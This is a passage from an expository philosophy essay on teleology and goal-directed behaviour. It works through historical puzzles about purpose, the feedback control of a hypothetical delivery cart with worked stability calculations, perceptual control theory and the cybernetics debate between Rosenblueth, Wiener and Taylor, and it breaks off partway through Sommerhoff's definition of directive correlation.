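# Purposive Mechanisms: Feedback, Stored Maps and Goals, and Whether Goal-Directed Behaviour Needs a Special Explanation

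## The puzzle about purpose and a machine to test it on

Teleology is the explanation of something by the end or goal it serves. Saying that a rabbit ran in order to escape a fox is a teleological explanation, while citing the nerve impulses that moved its legs is a mechanical one. Working biologists still explain things by their ends all the time, as Tugby points out in *Teleology*, an introduction to the recent metaphysics of the subject, although undergraduates often hear that Descartes and other early modern thinkers removed teleology from science. Since the 1940s, the debate has also covered machines that steer themselves towards a target and correct their own course. Some of these machines also carry a map of their surroundings. They behave as if they wanted to get somewhere and believed things about the way there. Philosophers disagree about whether such machines really have wants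 and beliefs, and about whether anything puzzling remains in purpose once somebody has built one.

A function is what a part is for, such as pumping blood, while a goal is what a whole system pursues. A coat peg, to use Tugby's example, has a function but no goal. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief that the shop is open is about the shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to represent or stand for things. Hopes and hatreds have intentionality just as much as intentions do, so it is not the same as doing something on purpose.

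### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James gave the classic picture of how purposive behaviour differs from merely physical behaviour. Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever without going round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly if nothing stands in his way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way past. The filings follow a fixed path that leads to the magnet only by accident, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path indefinitely. James made the same point with air bubbles and a frog, each under an upturned jar full of water. The bubbles lodge beneath the glass, but the frog explores until it finds its way down and out under the rim.

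James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the test of whether a mind is present. He knew that usefulness alone proves little, since digestion is useful and most people suppose that it works automatically. Physiologists of his day used a stricter test, whether an animal could still produce the same useful result after its machinery had changed. Their standard example was a headless frog, which uses its right foot to wipe acid off its right knee. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes argued that no mere trigger mechanism behaves like this, because the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right barrel is empty. James reported the argument but declined to say whether it was sound.

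In his own account, "the idea of the yet unrealized end" and the surrounding conditions together determine what an intelligent agent does. That phrase raises most of the difficulties about purpose.

### Three puzzles

Romeo sets off for the wall because of a meeting that has not taken place. Causes come before their effects, yet here a later event seems to account for an earlier one. Pasnau, in *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality* (2001), traces this objection back through several centuries. Spinoza complained that explaining things by their ends turns nature upside down, because it treats the effect as the cause. Anyone who holds that a stone fell from a roof in order to kill a man, for example, makes the man's death responsible for the fall. Thomas Aquinas had considered much the same objection some four hundred years earlier. He answered that the end, though it is achieved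 last, comes first in the agent's thoughts.

On the simplest reading of that answer, Romeo's present thought of the future meeting causes his behaviour, and the meeting itself causes nothing. This removes the backward causation, at least for creatures that think. It helps less with acorns and digestion, and Aquinas himself brought in God to direct the things in nature that have no thoughts. The reading is also incomplete. William of Ockham observed that a person walks for the sake of real health, not health as it exists in the mind, so even if the thought causes the walking, what the person wants lies outside the thought.

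Tugby favours a different reply, that a teleological explanation never required the future event to happen. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and a cut that never happens cannot cause the knife to be sharp. Few philosophers now believe that backward causation occurs, but Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, argues that it is an essential part of any understanding of teleology within a broadly deterministic framework.

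Tugby's reply raises a further difficulty, because the goal may never exist. Explorers have spent years looking for cities that were not there. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who brought intentionality into modern philosophy, thought this marked a deep difference between minds and everything else. In a 1911 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that a cause and its effect must both exist, whereas a person can think of a thing that does not exist. Caesar has to exist for Cleopatra to kiss him, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Brentano had already claimed in 1874 that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this. If he was right, no machine could be directed at a city that does not exist.

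Medieval writers had disagreed about this too. Ockham held that something that does not exist can still be a cause, because a person can love and desire it and so act for its sake. Within a decade, John Buridan found this unbelievable. He granted that everyone talks in terms of ends (an old woman asked why she is going to market will say that it is to buy a tunic), but he could not see how something that exists could depend on something that does not. He thought that the house a builder sets out to build is an effect of the building work, not a cause of it.

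Behaviour with a purpose can also fail. Romeo can fail to reach Juliet, but a falling stone that lodges on a ledge has not failed, because there was nothing it was supposed to do. James reports a version of this puzzle from the German philosopher Otto Liebmann. The way a slow clock runs follows inevitably from its construction and the laws of mechanics, just as it does for an accurate clock, so the laws give no reason to call one right and the other wrong. Yet when a man says that twice four is two, he may notice his error at once, although his brain has obeyed the laws of nature throughout. Liebmann concluded that people also answer to a law "from in front", the purpose for which the brain ought to act, whether or not it does.

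The standard of success need not depend on anybody noticing. In Tugby's example, neither a badly diseased heart nor a wooden spoon can pump blood, but only the heart is defective. Beliefs raise the same difficulty as hearts and errands, since a belief can be false. One attempt to explain how one thing can be about another starts from natural regularities, as when smoke means fire. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, notes that theories of this sort have had great difficulty with misrepresentation. Even once we have explained how smoke goes with fire, it is much harder to say what would make some particular smoke mistaken.

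### What a special explanation would be

Biologists have their own reasons for distrusting talk of purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists several from the biologist Ernst Mayr: such talk seems to invoke a life-force, require backward causation, conflict with mechanism, and attribute minds to things that lack them. These objections target rather different doctrines. People who say that purpose needs a special explanation have meant at least three things by it.

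The boldest claim is that purpose needs a non-physical cause. Vitalists held that physical properties alone could not explain how living things are organised towards goals, and that some vital force must also be at work. Hans Driesch and Henri Bergson carried the idea into the twentieth century with their concepts of "entelechy" and *élan vital*. If the vitalists were right, a physicist who traced every particle in a frog would still miss part of what makes it swim out from under the jar.

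A more careful claim is that purposive things are made only of ordinary matter but obey laws that nobody could derive from the laws of mechanics. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first laboratory of experimental psychology in 1879, seems to have held a similar view. According to Cziko, in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, Wundt thought that every mental process runs parallel with a physical one, but that purposeful behaviour requires control processes fundamentally different from mechanical causation. Tugby defends a related present-day view, that some powers of physical things are irreducibly directed at ends.

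The mildest claim is only about explanation. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, thought William Harvey's work on the circulation of the blood showed that mechanical and teleological explanations are compatible. The heart forces blood out because its muscle contracts, and it also beats in order to circulate the blood. Wundt, in an argument Cziko also relates, gave a reason to want both kinds of explanation. People greet their friends by waving, nodding, shouting and in many other ways, and even a detailed description of the forces in each case will not show what makes them all greetings unless it mentions the goal. Ernest Nagel, the philosopher of science, accepted both kinds of explanation but thought they differed mostly in emphasis, so that a patient biologist could in principle do without the teleological kind.

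James's own view is hard to classify. Cziko says that James can seem to believe in a separate soul, but James also wrote that brain and mind are connected in a way no one may ever understand.

### A delivery cart

The machines James and his contemporaries had in mind were shotguns, sewing machines and clocks. Liebmann found it absurd to imagine clockwork that noticed it was running slow and tried to correct itself. But steam engines had by then used governors for about a century, and a governor does correct its engine's speed, whether or not it notices anything. A somewhat more elaborate machine makes a better test.

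Imagine a small electric cart that carries parcels around a building. Its memory contains a map, in the form of a list of corridors with their lengths:

- A–B, 10 metres
- B–G, 10 metres
- A–C, 15 metres
- C–G, 15 metres
- C–D, 5 metres

The letters stand for junctions and delivery points. Another place in the memory holds a single letter, the stored goal, which sets the cart's destination. The cart starts at A. A short program works out the possible routes from A to the stored goal, leaves out any that use a corridor marked closed, adds up the lengths and picks the route with the smallest total. The cart then drives along that route, steering by negative feedback. Sensors measure how far it has drifted from the middle of the corridor, and this measurement controls the steering so as to reduce the drift.

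With G as the stored goal, the cart has a choice between A–B–G, which is 10 + 10 = 20 metres, and A–C–G, which is 15 + 15 = 30 metres. It goes by way of B. Changing one entry in the memory changes the route:

| Corridors on the map | Stored goal | Possible routes | Route taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All open | G | Via B, 20 m; via C, 30 m | Via B |
| B–G marked closed | G | Via C, 30 m | Via C |
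| All open | D | Via C, 20 m; via B, G and C, 40 m | Via C |

In the second case the direct way is shut and the cart takes a longer one to the same place, roughly as Romeo does at the wall. In the third case it sets off down the same corridor as in the second, but the map is unchanged and the goal is different. Someone who only saw the cart turn towards C could not tell whether a change in the map or in the goal was responsible.

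All three puzzles apply to the cart. A porter who sees it turn towards B will say that it turned in order to get to G, although its arrival at G is still in the future. If the builders bricked up G last week, the cart is heading for a place that no longer exists. If it ends up at the wrong door, the porter will say that something has gone wrong, even though every wheel and circuit obeyed the laws of physics.

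### The no-mystery argument

A functional state is a state identified by its causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of. The cart's stored goal is a functional state because it could be an electric charge in a chip, a punched card or a brass lever, provided that the operator's order sets it and it then fixes the destination the program plans for.

Many people who learn how such a cart works feel that the puzzles about purpose ought to go away. We can reconstruct their reaction as the following argument, which we will call the no-mystery argument.

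1. Every step in what the cart does has an ordinary physical cause.
2. The cart's behaviour is goal-directed in the same sense in which an animal's is.
3. The cart's map and stored goal do the work that belief and desire do in an animal or a person.
4. A state that does the work of a belief or a desire is a belief or a desire.

Therefore neither goal-directed behaviour, nor belief, nor desire needs a special explanation.

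An engineer could support the first premise by tracing the causes of a single trip, from the charge in the memory through the program to the current in the motors. At each stage, the engineer would find an earlier physical event that produced the next, and no future event would be among the causes.

The second premise extends the result from carts to animals. Without it, the cart would only show that a machine can imitate purpose. Norbert Wiener and his colleagues made a claim of this kind in 1943, proposing that purposeful behaviour in both animals and machines is behaviour controlled by feedback. Someone could accept this and still deny that the cart believes anything, just as many people would deny that a thermostat does.

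The third premise, about how the cart is organised, introduces belief and desire. When an operator marks B–G closed and leaves the goal alone, the cart changes its route much as a person would on hearing that the corridor was shut. Changing the goal but not the map alters the route as a change of mind about the errand would. The fourth premise is that beliefs and desires are functional states. This is a thesis about what beliefs and desires are, so no inspection of the cart could confirm it. A critic who thinks that a belief must also be conscious, or must get its meaning from some source other than the cart's designers, can accept everything the engineer says and reject the argument at this premise.

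The conclusion is stronger or weaker depending on what "special explanation" means. Someone who rejects Driesch's view only has to deny that purposive behaviour needs any cause beyond the physical ones, but someone who rejects Wundt's must also claim that the laws of purposive behaviour follow from the laws of mechanics and a description of how the parts fit together. A reader could accept both claims and still agree with Boyle that "it turned towards B in order to get to G" explains something about the cart that a list of voltages leaves out.

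## How negative feedback works

The cart steers by negative feedback. Its steering is the simplest part of the machine that seems to have an aim, so it is a good test of premise 1 of the no-mystery argument, that every step has an ordinary physical cause.

### Round the loop

In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, the neuroscientist Henry Yin (2013) gives the example of a thermostat set to 25 °C in a room at 10 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature. A comparator subtracts this measurement from the reference value, the temperature on the dial, to produce an error signal of 25 − 10 = 15 degrees. The error signal switches on the effector, the heating, which warms the room, and the sensor measures the new temperature. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and at 25 °C the heating goes off. If somebody opens a window and the temperature drops, the error returns and the heating comes back on.

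The thermostat measures only the room's temperature. It needs no separate sensors for open windows or snow on the roof, because anything that cools the room lowers the temperature reading. Yin also points out that nobody could predict the heating's output from the dial setting or the temperature alone, because the output depends on the difference between them.

Feedback is negative when the loop's response opposes the change that set it off. Positive feedback adds to the change, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and a faint sound grows into a howl.

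Devices with negative feedback are much older than the theory. In *The Engineering of Purpose*, Cziko traces them back to a water clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic, built in Alexandria in the third century BC. The most famous is the governor that James Watt designed for steam engines in 1788. The engine turns a vertical shaft with a heavy metal ball hanging on each side. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If it slows down, gravity pulls the balls back in and the valve opens wider. The weight of the balls and the shape of the linkage determine the speed that the governor maintains. It needs no dial to set that speed and no subtraction to compare it with the actual speed, because the balance between gravity and the outward swing of the balls adjusts the valve directly.

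| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Watt governor | Cart's steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Spinning balls | Sensors facing the walls |
| Reference value | Temperature on the dial | Speed fixed by weights and linkage | Zero drift |
| Comparator | Circuit that subtracts | Gravity against outward swing | Subtraction in the program |
| Error signal | Degrees below the setting | Height of the balls | Drift, with its sign reversed |
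| Effector | Heating | Steam valve | Steering motor |
| Surroundings | Room and weather | Engine and its load | Corridor and floor |

A steam engine without a governor runs under open-loop control, in which nothing measures the result and corrects it. Lund University's *Feedback* (2018), a lecture for engineering students, gives the engine's steady speed as (M − L)/D, where M is the driving torque, L the load torque and D a friction constant. With M = 10 and D = 2, in arbitrary units, a load of 4 gives a speed of 3 and a load of 6 gives a speed of 2. So every time a mill hand connects another loom, the whole mill slows down unless somebody adjusts the steam valve.

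### The cart's steering in numbers

Let y be the cart's distance in centimetres from the centre line of the corridor, counting the right-hand side as positive. The cart measures y at regular intervals. Its reference value is zero, so its error signal is 0 − y, and before the next measurement it moves by k times that error. Engineers call k the gain. Suppose also that a worn wheel pulls the cart to the right by d = 2 cm in each interval. Then

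y_next = y − k·y + d.

The cart starts 10 cm off centre. What happens next depends on the gain:

| Gain k | Successive values of y (cm) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | Drifts into the wall |
| 0.5 | 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75, 4.375 | Settles at 4 |
| 1 | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Reaches 2 in one step and stays |
| 1.5 | 10, −3, 3.5, 0.25, 1.875 | Overshoots, then settles at 1.33 |
| 2 | 10, −8, 10, −8, 10 | Swings for ever |
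| 2.5 | 10, −13, 21.5, −30.25, 47.375 | Swings ever wider |

To find where a run settles, set y_next equal to y. The rule then gives k·y = d, so the resting point is d/k, which for k = 0.5 is 2/0.5 = 4 cm. Now write z for the cart's distance from the resting point, so that z = y − d/k. Putting this into the rule gives

z_next = (1 − k)·z.

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − k. With k = 0.5, the distance halves every time, from 6 to 3 to 1.5. With k = 1.5, the multiplier is −0.5, so the distance still halves but the cart changes sides at each step. With k = 2.5, the multiplier is −1.5, and the distance grows by half at each step. The distance shrinks only if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so the steering is stable only for 0 < k < 2. A complete feedback loop that always corrects in the right direction can still drive the cart into the wall if its corrections are too large.

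Even the stable runs end with some error. The cart has to steer 2 cm to the left in every interval to cancel the pull, and under this rule it steers only when there is an error. A simple Watt governor has the same defect. A heavier load needs more steam, but the valve stays wider open only if the balls hang lower, which happens only if the engine runs slower.

The usual cure is integral action, which adds up past errors and steers by the total as well. Let S be the sum of all the drifts so far, including the latest, and let m be a second gain:

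y_next = y − k·y − m·S + d.

With k = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the drift runs 10, 6, 3.4, 1.76, 0.76, 0.19, overshoots by about 0.3 cm, and then returns to zero. It can settle only at zero, because S keeps changing as long as y differs from zero. By the end S has reached 20, and m·S = 0.1 × 20 = 2 cm, which equals the pull. The cart now steers left even with no present error, because S is the sum of its earlier errors. Too large an m makes the steering unstable again (the limit is 4 − 2k, or 3 in this case).

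An engineer could do without sensors by measuring the pull once and programming the cart to steer 2 cm to the left in every interval. This open-loop cart would travel in a straight line, but if it began 10 cm off centre, it would stay 10 cm off centre. If a parcel loaded on one side then raised the pull to 3 cm, the cart would drift towards the wall by 1 cm per interval. Under feedback with k = 0.5, the same parcel moves the resting point from 4 cm to 6 cm off centre, and with integral action the cart returns to the centre.

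Feedback can also compensate for wear in a device's own parts. Cziko describes the amplifiers that Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, designed in 1927 for undersea telephone cables. The amplifiers had to work for perhaps twenty years without maintenance, even though their vacuum tubes weakened every year. Black gave them far more amplification than they needed and used negative feedback to cancel most of it, so their performance hardly changed as the tubes weakened.

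### Overshoot, delay and tremor

In the table, the steering becomes unstable only when a correction is more than twice as large as the error. If a delay makes the cart steer by its previous measurement instead of its latest one, the limit on k drops from 2 to 1. A gain of 1.5, which settled before, now produces 10, −3, −16, −9.5, 16.5, 32.75 and so on, because the cart keeps correcting for where it used to be.

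Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow emphasised this kind of failure in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the paper that brought feedback into the debate about purpose. They described a machine that steers towards a moving light. If the machine overshoots badly when the light moves, it receives an even stronger signal from the other side and swings back too far, and the oscillations grow until it misses the light altogether. They compared this with a patient who has damage to the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Because of this similarity, they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement.

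Later experiments support part of this. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching*, asked 11 patients and 11 healthy people of similar ages to follow an unpredictable moving dot with a cursor controlled by bending one elbow. In some trials the cursor moved 35 per cent further than the hand, and in others 35 per cent less far. Both groups adjusted their movements by similar amounts, so the patients were evidently using visual feedback. But the patients lagged further behind than the healthy people when the dot moved fast. In the models that fitted best, the patients corrected their movements with the same gain as the healthy people but received feedback about their own arms 141 to 183 milliseconds late, whereas the healthy people behaved as if they had no such delay. The team proposes that a healthy cerebellum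 helps to predict where the arm is now, before sensory feedback arrives.

In *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, a preprint from the same laboratory, Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) found a smaller difference in feedback delay when people made freer arm movements in virtual reality (144 milliseconds for patients against 123 for healthy people). In this study the patients' gain was also lower, at 1.0 against 1.3. Raising the gain to the healthy level in a simulation made the tracking slightly worse, so the low gain may be a way of coping with slow feedback, much as an engineer would reduce k on a cart with slow sensors. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore seem to have been right to connect the tremor with badly timed feedback, but they gave the cerebellum too large a part in that feedback, since the loop survives the damage.

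### Controlling what is sensed

Strictly, a thermostat controls the reading of its own sensor rather than the temperature of the room, so a candle under the sensor will leave the room cold. The same is true of the cart. Suppose it finds the centre line by comparing its distances from the two walls. If somebody leans a long panel against the left-hand wall so that it sticks out 20 cm into the corridor, the cart will run 10 cm to the right of the true centre with an error signal of zero.

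William T. Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, made this the basis of a general account of behaviour called perceptual control theory. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do, varying their actions to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, illustrates the difference with a car's cruise control. Someone who knows it is holding the car at 65 miles per hour can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will burn, because the fuel supply must vary with hills and headwinds.

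Powers tested the idea with a handle and a screen. A practised subject tried to keep a short bar of light level with a row of dots for about 60 seconds. The height of the bar was the position of the handle plus a slowly varying random number from a computer, which the subject could not see. Without the subject's corrections, the bar would have wandered all over the screen, but it typically stayed level with the dots to within about 2 per cent of the full scale. The movements of the handle were almost a mirror image of the random number, and the correlation between them was normally above 0.99 in magnitude. The correlation between the handle and the bar was normally below 0.1.

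These figures look paradoxical, since the subject could detect the disturbance only by looking at the bar. The loop gain explains them. This is the product of all the multiplying factors around the loop, which Powers put at 30 or more for most practised subjects. At a loop gain of 30, a disturbance that would have moved the bar by 31 units moves it by 1, because the hand cancels the other 30. The remaining movement is too small and irregular to show much relation to the hand's movements, even though the subject has nothing else to guide the hand.

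A spectator who watched only the handle could probably not tell what the subject was trying to do. Powers proposed a test in which the experimenter disturbs a quantity that the person might be controlling and sees whether the person's actions cancel the disturbance. In another of his experiments, the screen showed four bars, each with its own random disturbance, and the handle moved all four, two upwards and two downwards. The subject chose one and held it still. Powers calculated how much each bar would have wandered if the handle had moved independently of the disturbances, and compared this with how much it did wander. Three bars wandered about as much as expected and one wandered far less. Covering that bar with a strip of cardboard destroyed the subject's control of it, while covering the others made no difference, which confirmed that the subject had to see the bar to control it.

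The test works on the cart as well. If a porter pushes it sideways it returns to the centre line, so its position across the corridor is a controlled quantity. If he tilts the parcel on top, the parcel stays tilted. (The leaning panel would then show him that the controlled quantity is really the difference between two sensor readings.)

It is less clear how much behaviour the theory covers. Powers told his subjects what to do, and the task can hardly be done without feedback. He also warned against assuming that all behaviour involves control. Some movements are too quick to correct, and Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a snake striking at a frog. Yin argues that the brain could not calculate its movements in advance, because it would need to know the mass of each part of the arm, the properties of the muscles and a good deal of trigonometry. But Cao and colleagues could separate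 their subjects' tracking into a correction based on the visible error and a planned response based on the target alone, so people probably use both.

Powers also insisted that an organism's reference values, unlike a machine's, cannot be set from outside. A person can turn a thermostat's dial but cannot directly reset the speed at which a driver wants to travel. In his theory, one loop's reference values come from the output of a higher loop. The cart could have a simple version of this. To pass a parked trolley, the route program could change the steering loop's reference value from 0 to 30 cm, and the steering loop would move the cart over without further instruction about how to turn the wheels.

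### Circular causation

Yin thinks the ordinary picture of causes doesn't fit feedback. He writes that "linear causation is always wrong in explaining the behavior of control systems", and describes the closed loop as circular causation. If he is right, premise 1 is doubtful, because the engineer who traces the current in the steering motor back to a sensor reading, and the reading back to the cart's position, will find that the position depends on the steering.

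One of Yin's reasons is that a thermostat's input and output bear no consistent relation to each other. The room stays at much the same temperature all year while the heating bill goes up and down, so no formula could turn one into the other. This is correct, and it is a real problem for psychologists who look for the causes of behaviour by correlating stimuli with responses. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated an integral controller. The controller's output and the sensed quantity act directly on each other, yet their correlation was 0.002. The output and the disturbance, which are connected only through the sensed quantity, had a correlation of −0.999. But Kennaway wrote the equations, and so knew exactly what caused what. The simulation shows that correlations are a poor guide to causes in a control system, but gives no reason to think that the causes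 are missing or peculiar.

The cart with integral action is a smaller example of the same point. It settles with a reading of zero whether the pull is 2 cm or 3 cm, but in each interval it steers 2 cm to the left in the first case and 3 cm in the second. The present reading cannot explain this difference because it is the same in both cases. The difference comes from the running total in the memory, which earlier readings have brought to 20 in the first case and 30 in the second.

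Yin's other reason is that the output acts on the input at the same time as the input acts on the system. Textbook equations often do let the two quantities determine each other at a single instant. Powers explained his use of such equations by comparing them with the usual treatment of a lever, in which physicists write as if both ends moved at once and ignore the short time a push takes to travel along the bar. In an actual thermostat, the heater takes time to warm the air, and the air takes time to warm the sensor.

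The events in the circular diagram form a chain over time. A drift of 10 cm at the cart's first measurement causes a correction of 5 cm, which together with the pull leaves a drift of 7 cm at the second measurement. That drift causes a correction of 3.5 cm, and so on. Drift and steering cause each other, but no particular drift causes itself. The diagram is a circle because the same parts measure and correct the drift each time.

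Powers worked through his own loop step by step in much the same way. He found that the calculation goes wrong if the output jumps all the way to its new value at each step, at least when the loop gain is large. If the output moves a small enough fraction of the way, the loop ends up in the state given by the simultaneous equations. With a loop gain of 30, it settles in one step when the fraction is 1/31 and oscillates forever when the fraction is 2/31. The cart likewise settles in one step at a gain of 1 and oscillates forever at a gain of 2.

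If by linear causation Yin means that a stimulus causes a response which has no effect on the stimulus, he is right that closed loops do not work like that. But he also uses the term to include the assumption that causes precede their effects, and nothing in a thermostat conflicts with that. The engineer can accept that nobody will understand why the room stays at 25 °C without considering the whole loop, and still find an earlier physical cause for each burst of heat, which is all Premise 1 requires.

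Negative feedback also does not require a future state to affect the present. Rosenblueth and colleagues kept the word "teleology" but dropped the requirement that a cause come later than its effect, though they left the general question of causation aside. The reference value is a present state of the machine, such as a dial position or a number in memory, and it acts through the comparator. The state the machine steers towards may never occur. The cart with k = 0.5 starts 10 cm from the centre line and settles 4 cm from it, but every correction it makes uses the zero stored in its memory.

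## Goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour

Premise 2 of the no-mystery argument is that the cart's behaviour is goal-directed in the same sense as an animal's. The claim's first defenders thought that anyone could check it by watching, without opening up the machine or the animal. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project achieved little, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. He and Bigelow then set out with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to classify every kind of behaviour.

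### Four questions about behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored what is inside objects. They looked only at an object's output and how it depends on the input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers rolling stones as well as hunting cats, so they classified behaviour with a series of yes-or-no questions, asking each one only about behaviour for which the previous answer was yes.

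| Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the object itself supply the energy of its output? | Active | Passive, like a thrown stone |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless, or random |
| Do signals from the goal change the behaviour on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological" | Non-feedback, like a snake's strike |
| Does the object aim at where its target is going to be? | Predictive, like a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive, like an amoeba |

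"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo reaches such a condition when it hits a ship.

They also ranked predictions by order. A cat that runs to where the mouse will be predicts one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict both the target's path and the stone's, and shooting with a bow requires a prediction of an even higher order. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because a smell gives it information about space but not about time. They suggested that other mammals may manage only low orders of prediction, and that this may be part of the difference between them and people.

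The cart is active because its battery drives it. Its steering is purposeful and uses feedback, with the centre line as the goal. Its journey to G is harder to classify. The cart receives no signal from G, and Rosenblueth and colleagues gave a similar machine, set to strike a luminous object although it cannot detect light, as an example of non-feedback behaviour. So the cart's steering counts as teleological and its delivery of the parcel does not, though a porter would expect the reverse. They added that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need a signal from the goal at some time. For the cart, that signal could only be the measurements somebody took when drawing up the map.

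### Interpreted or intrinsic

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but it runs without moving towards any particular final condition. A gun may be used for a purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how it works, since its owner can fire it at random. In contrast, they called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", and noted that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

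The phrase "intrinsically purposeful" is hard to reconcile with their definition, on which behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as" directed to a goal. Interpretation depends on the interpreter, and someone with enough imagination could find a goal in a falling stone. But if the torpedo is intrinsically purposeful, it would be so even if nobody had ever thought about it.

They saw that the wording was vague, and defended it by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water selects the purpose of getting the glass to the mouth, and the muscles do the rest automatically. They took this selection to be a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. They thought it explained why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor cortex, since the electrode triggers an output rather than a purpose. Still, they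 conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "operationally largely meaningless" and kept the concept because it was useful. The appeal to voluntary action also cannot justify calling the torpedo purposeful, since a torpedo makes no decisions.

Their definition of "teleological" is more precise. It covers only purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the error, or difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", controls the behaviour. The opposite of teleological behaviour is therefore non-teleological behaviour, not determinism. An investigator can look for negative feedback, but must still interpret some final state as the purpose.

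Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that the cybernetic account inherited an ambiguity between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose from earlier behaviourist psychology. In a usage he traces to Aristotle and Kant, a knife has an extrinsic purpose, given by its maker or user, while an organism has an intrinsic purpose that comes from its own activity. By this standard the torpedo's purpose is extrinsic, because a navy gave it that purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to have meant instead that homing in on the target is part of how the torpedo itself works, which is not true of the gun. A machine could be purposeful in that sense even if somebody else gave it its purpose. Nahas thinks this is not enough, because a goal must originate in the agent that has it.

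### Taylor and the car

The paper became better known after Wiener published his book *Cybernetics* in 1948, and the philosopher Richard Taylor then examined its definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor 1950). He observed that, under the paper's definition of behaviour, a perfectly static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noticed that the paper never defines correlation. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and it is hard to think of a final condition that fails this test. A clock that breaks down at midnight, for instance, has come to rest in a definite relation to the end of the day. If that is enough for a goal, the contrast between the clock and the torpedo disappears. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in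 human purposes.

Negative feedback does not obviously help to explain what a goal is. The 1943 definition refers to a margin of error "with reference to a relatively specific goal", so using it to explain goals would be circular. Taylor's restatement leaves out the goal and requires only that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. That definition also applies to anything that meets more resistance the further it moves, including a stretched rubber band.

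In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to a critic who, they complained, seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They imagined a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being was driving it or mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it. They also denied that a designer's intentions settle what a machine's goal is. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their example of a weapon whose organisation directs it to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions.

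The example shows that the two cars share a pattern of behaviour. The expected answer to the question about the car is "none", which is surely right for the man on the road, because he has to jump the same way in either case. But an analysis that leaves out the inside of the car was unlikely to reveal a difference between two cars that differ only on the inside. Taylor could agree that the cars share a pattern of behaviour and still deny that this pattern is what we mean by purpose.

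Taylor took roughly that line in his rejoinder. He admitted that he had given no account of purpose himself, and now proposed that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires something and believes that behaving in this way will bring it about. He meant both "desires" and "believes" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also remarked that an agent does not have to watch his own behaviour to find out what he is trying to do.

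If Taylor is right, premise 2 depends on premises 3 and 4. The cart could be goal-directed in the way a person is only if it already had beliefs and desires, which the later premises are supposed to show. But in Taylor's broad sense of "belief", a person can believe something without thinking about it, so the cart may believe that corridor B–G is open simply because its map lists it as open. The cyberneticists can decide whether the cart is goal-directed without first deciding whether it has beliefs and desires, but they then have to define a goal without mentioning wants.

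### Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel

Several philosophers and biologists tried to do this more exactly. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), started from the fact that purposeful behaviour fits its circumstances. He called this fit directive correlation. Take a response R and a state of the surroundings E at the same moment, and a later outcome G. R and E are directively correlated with respect to G if:

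- some earlier variable influences both R and E;
- for every value which that variable might have had, within some range, the resulting R and E would together have produced G;
- mismatched pairs, such as the R from one case with the E from another, would not have produced G.

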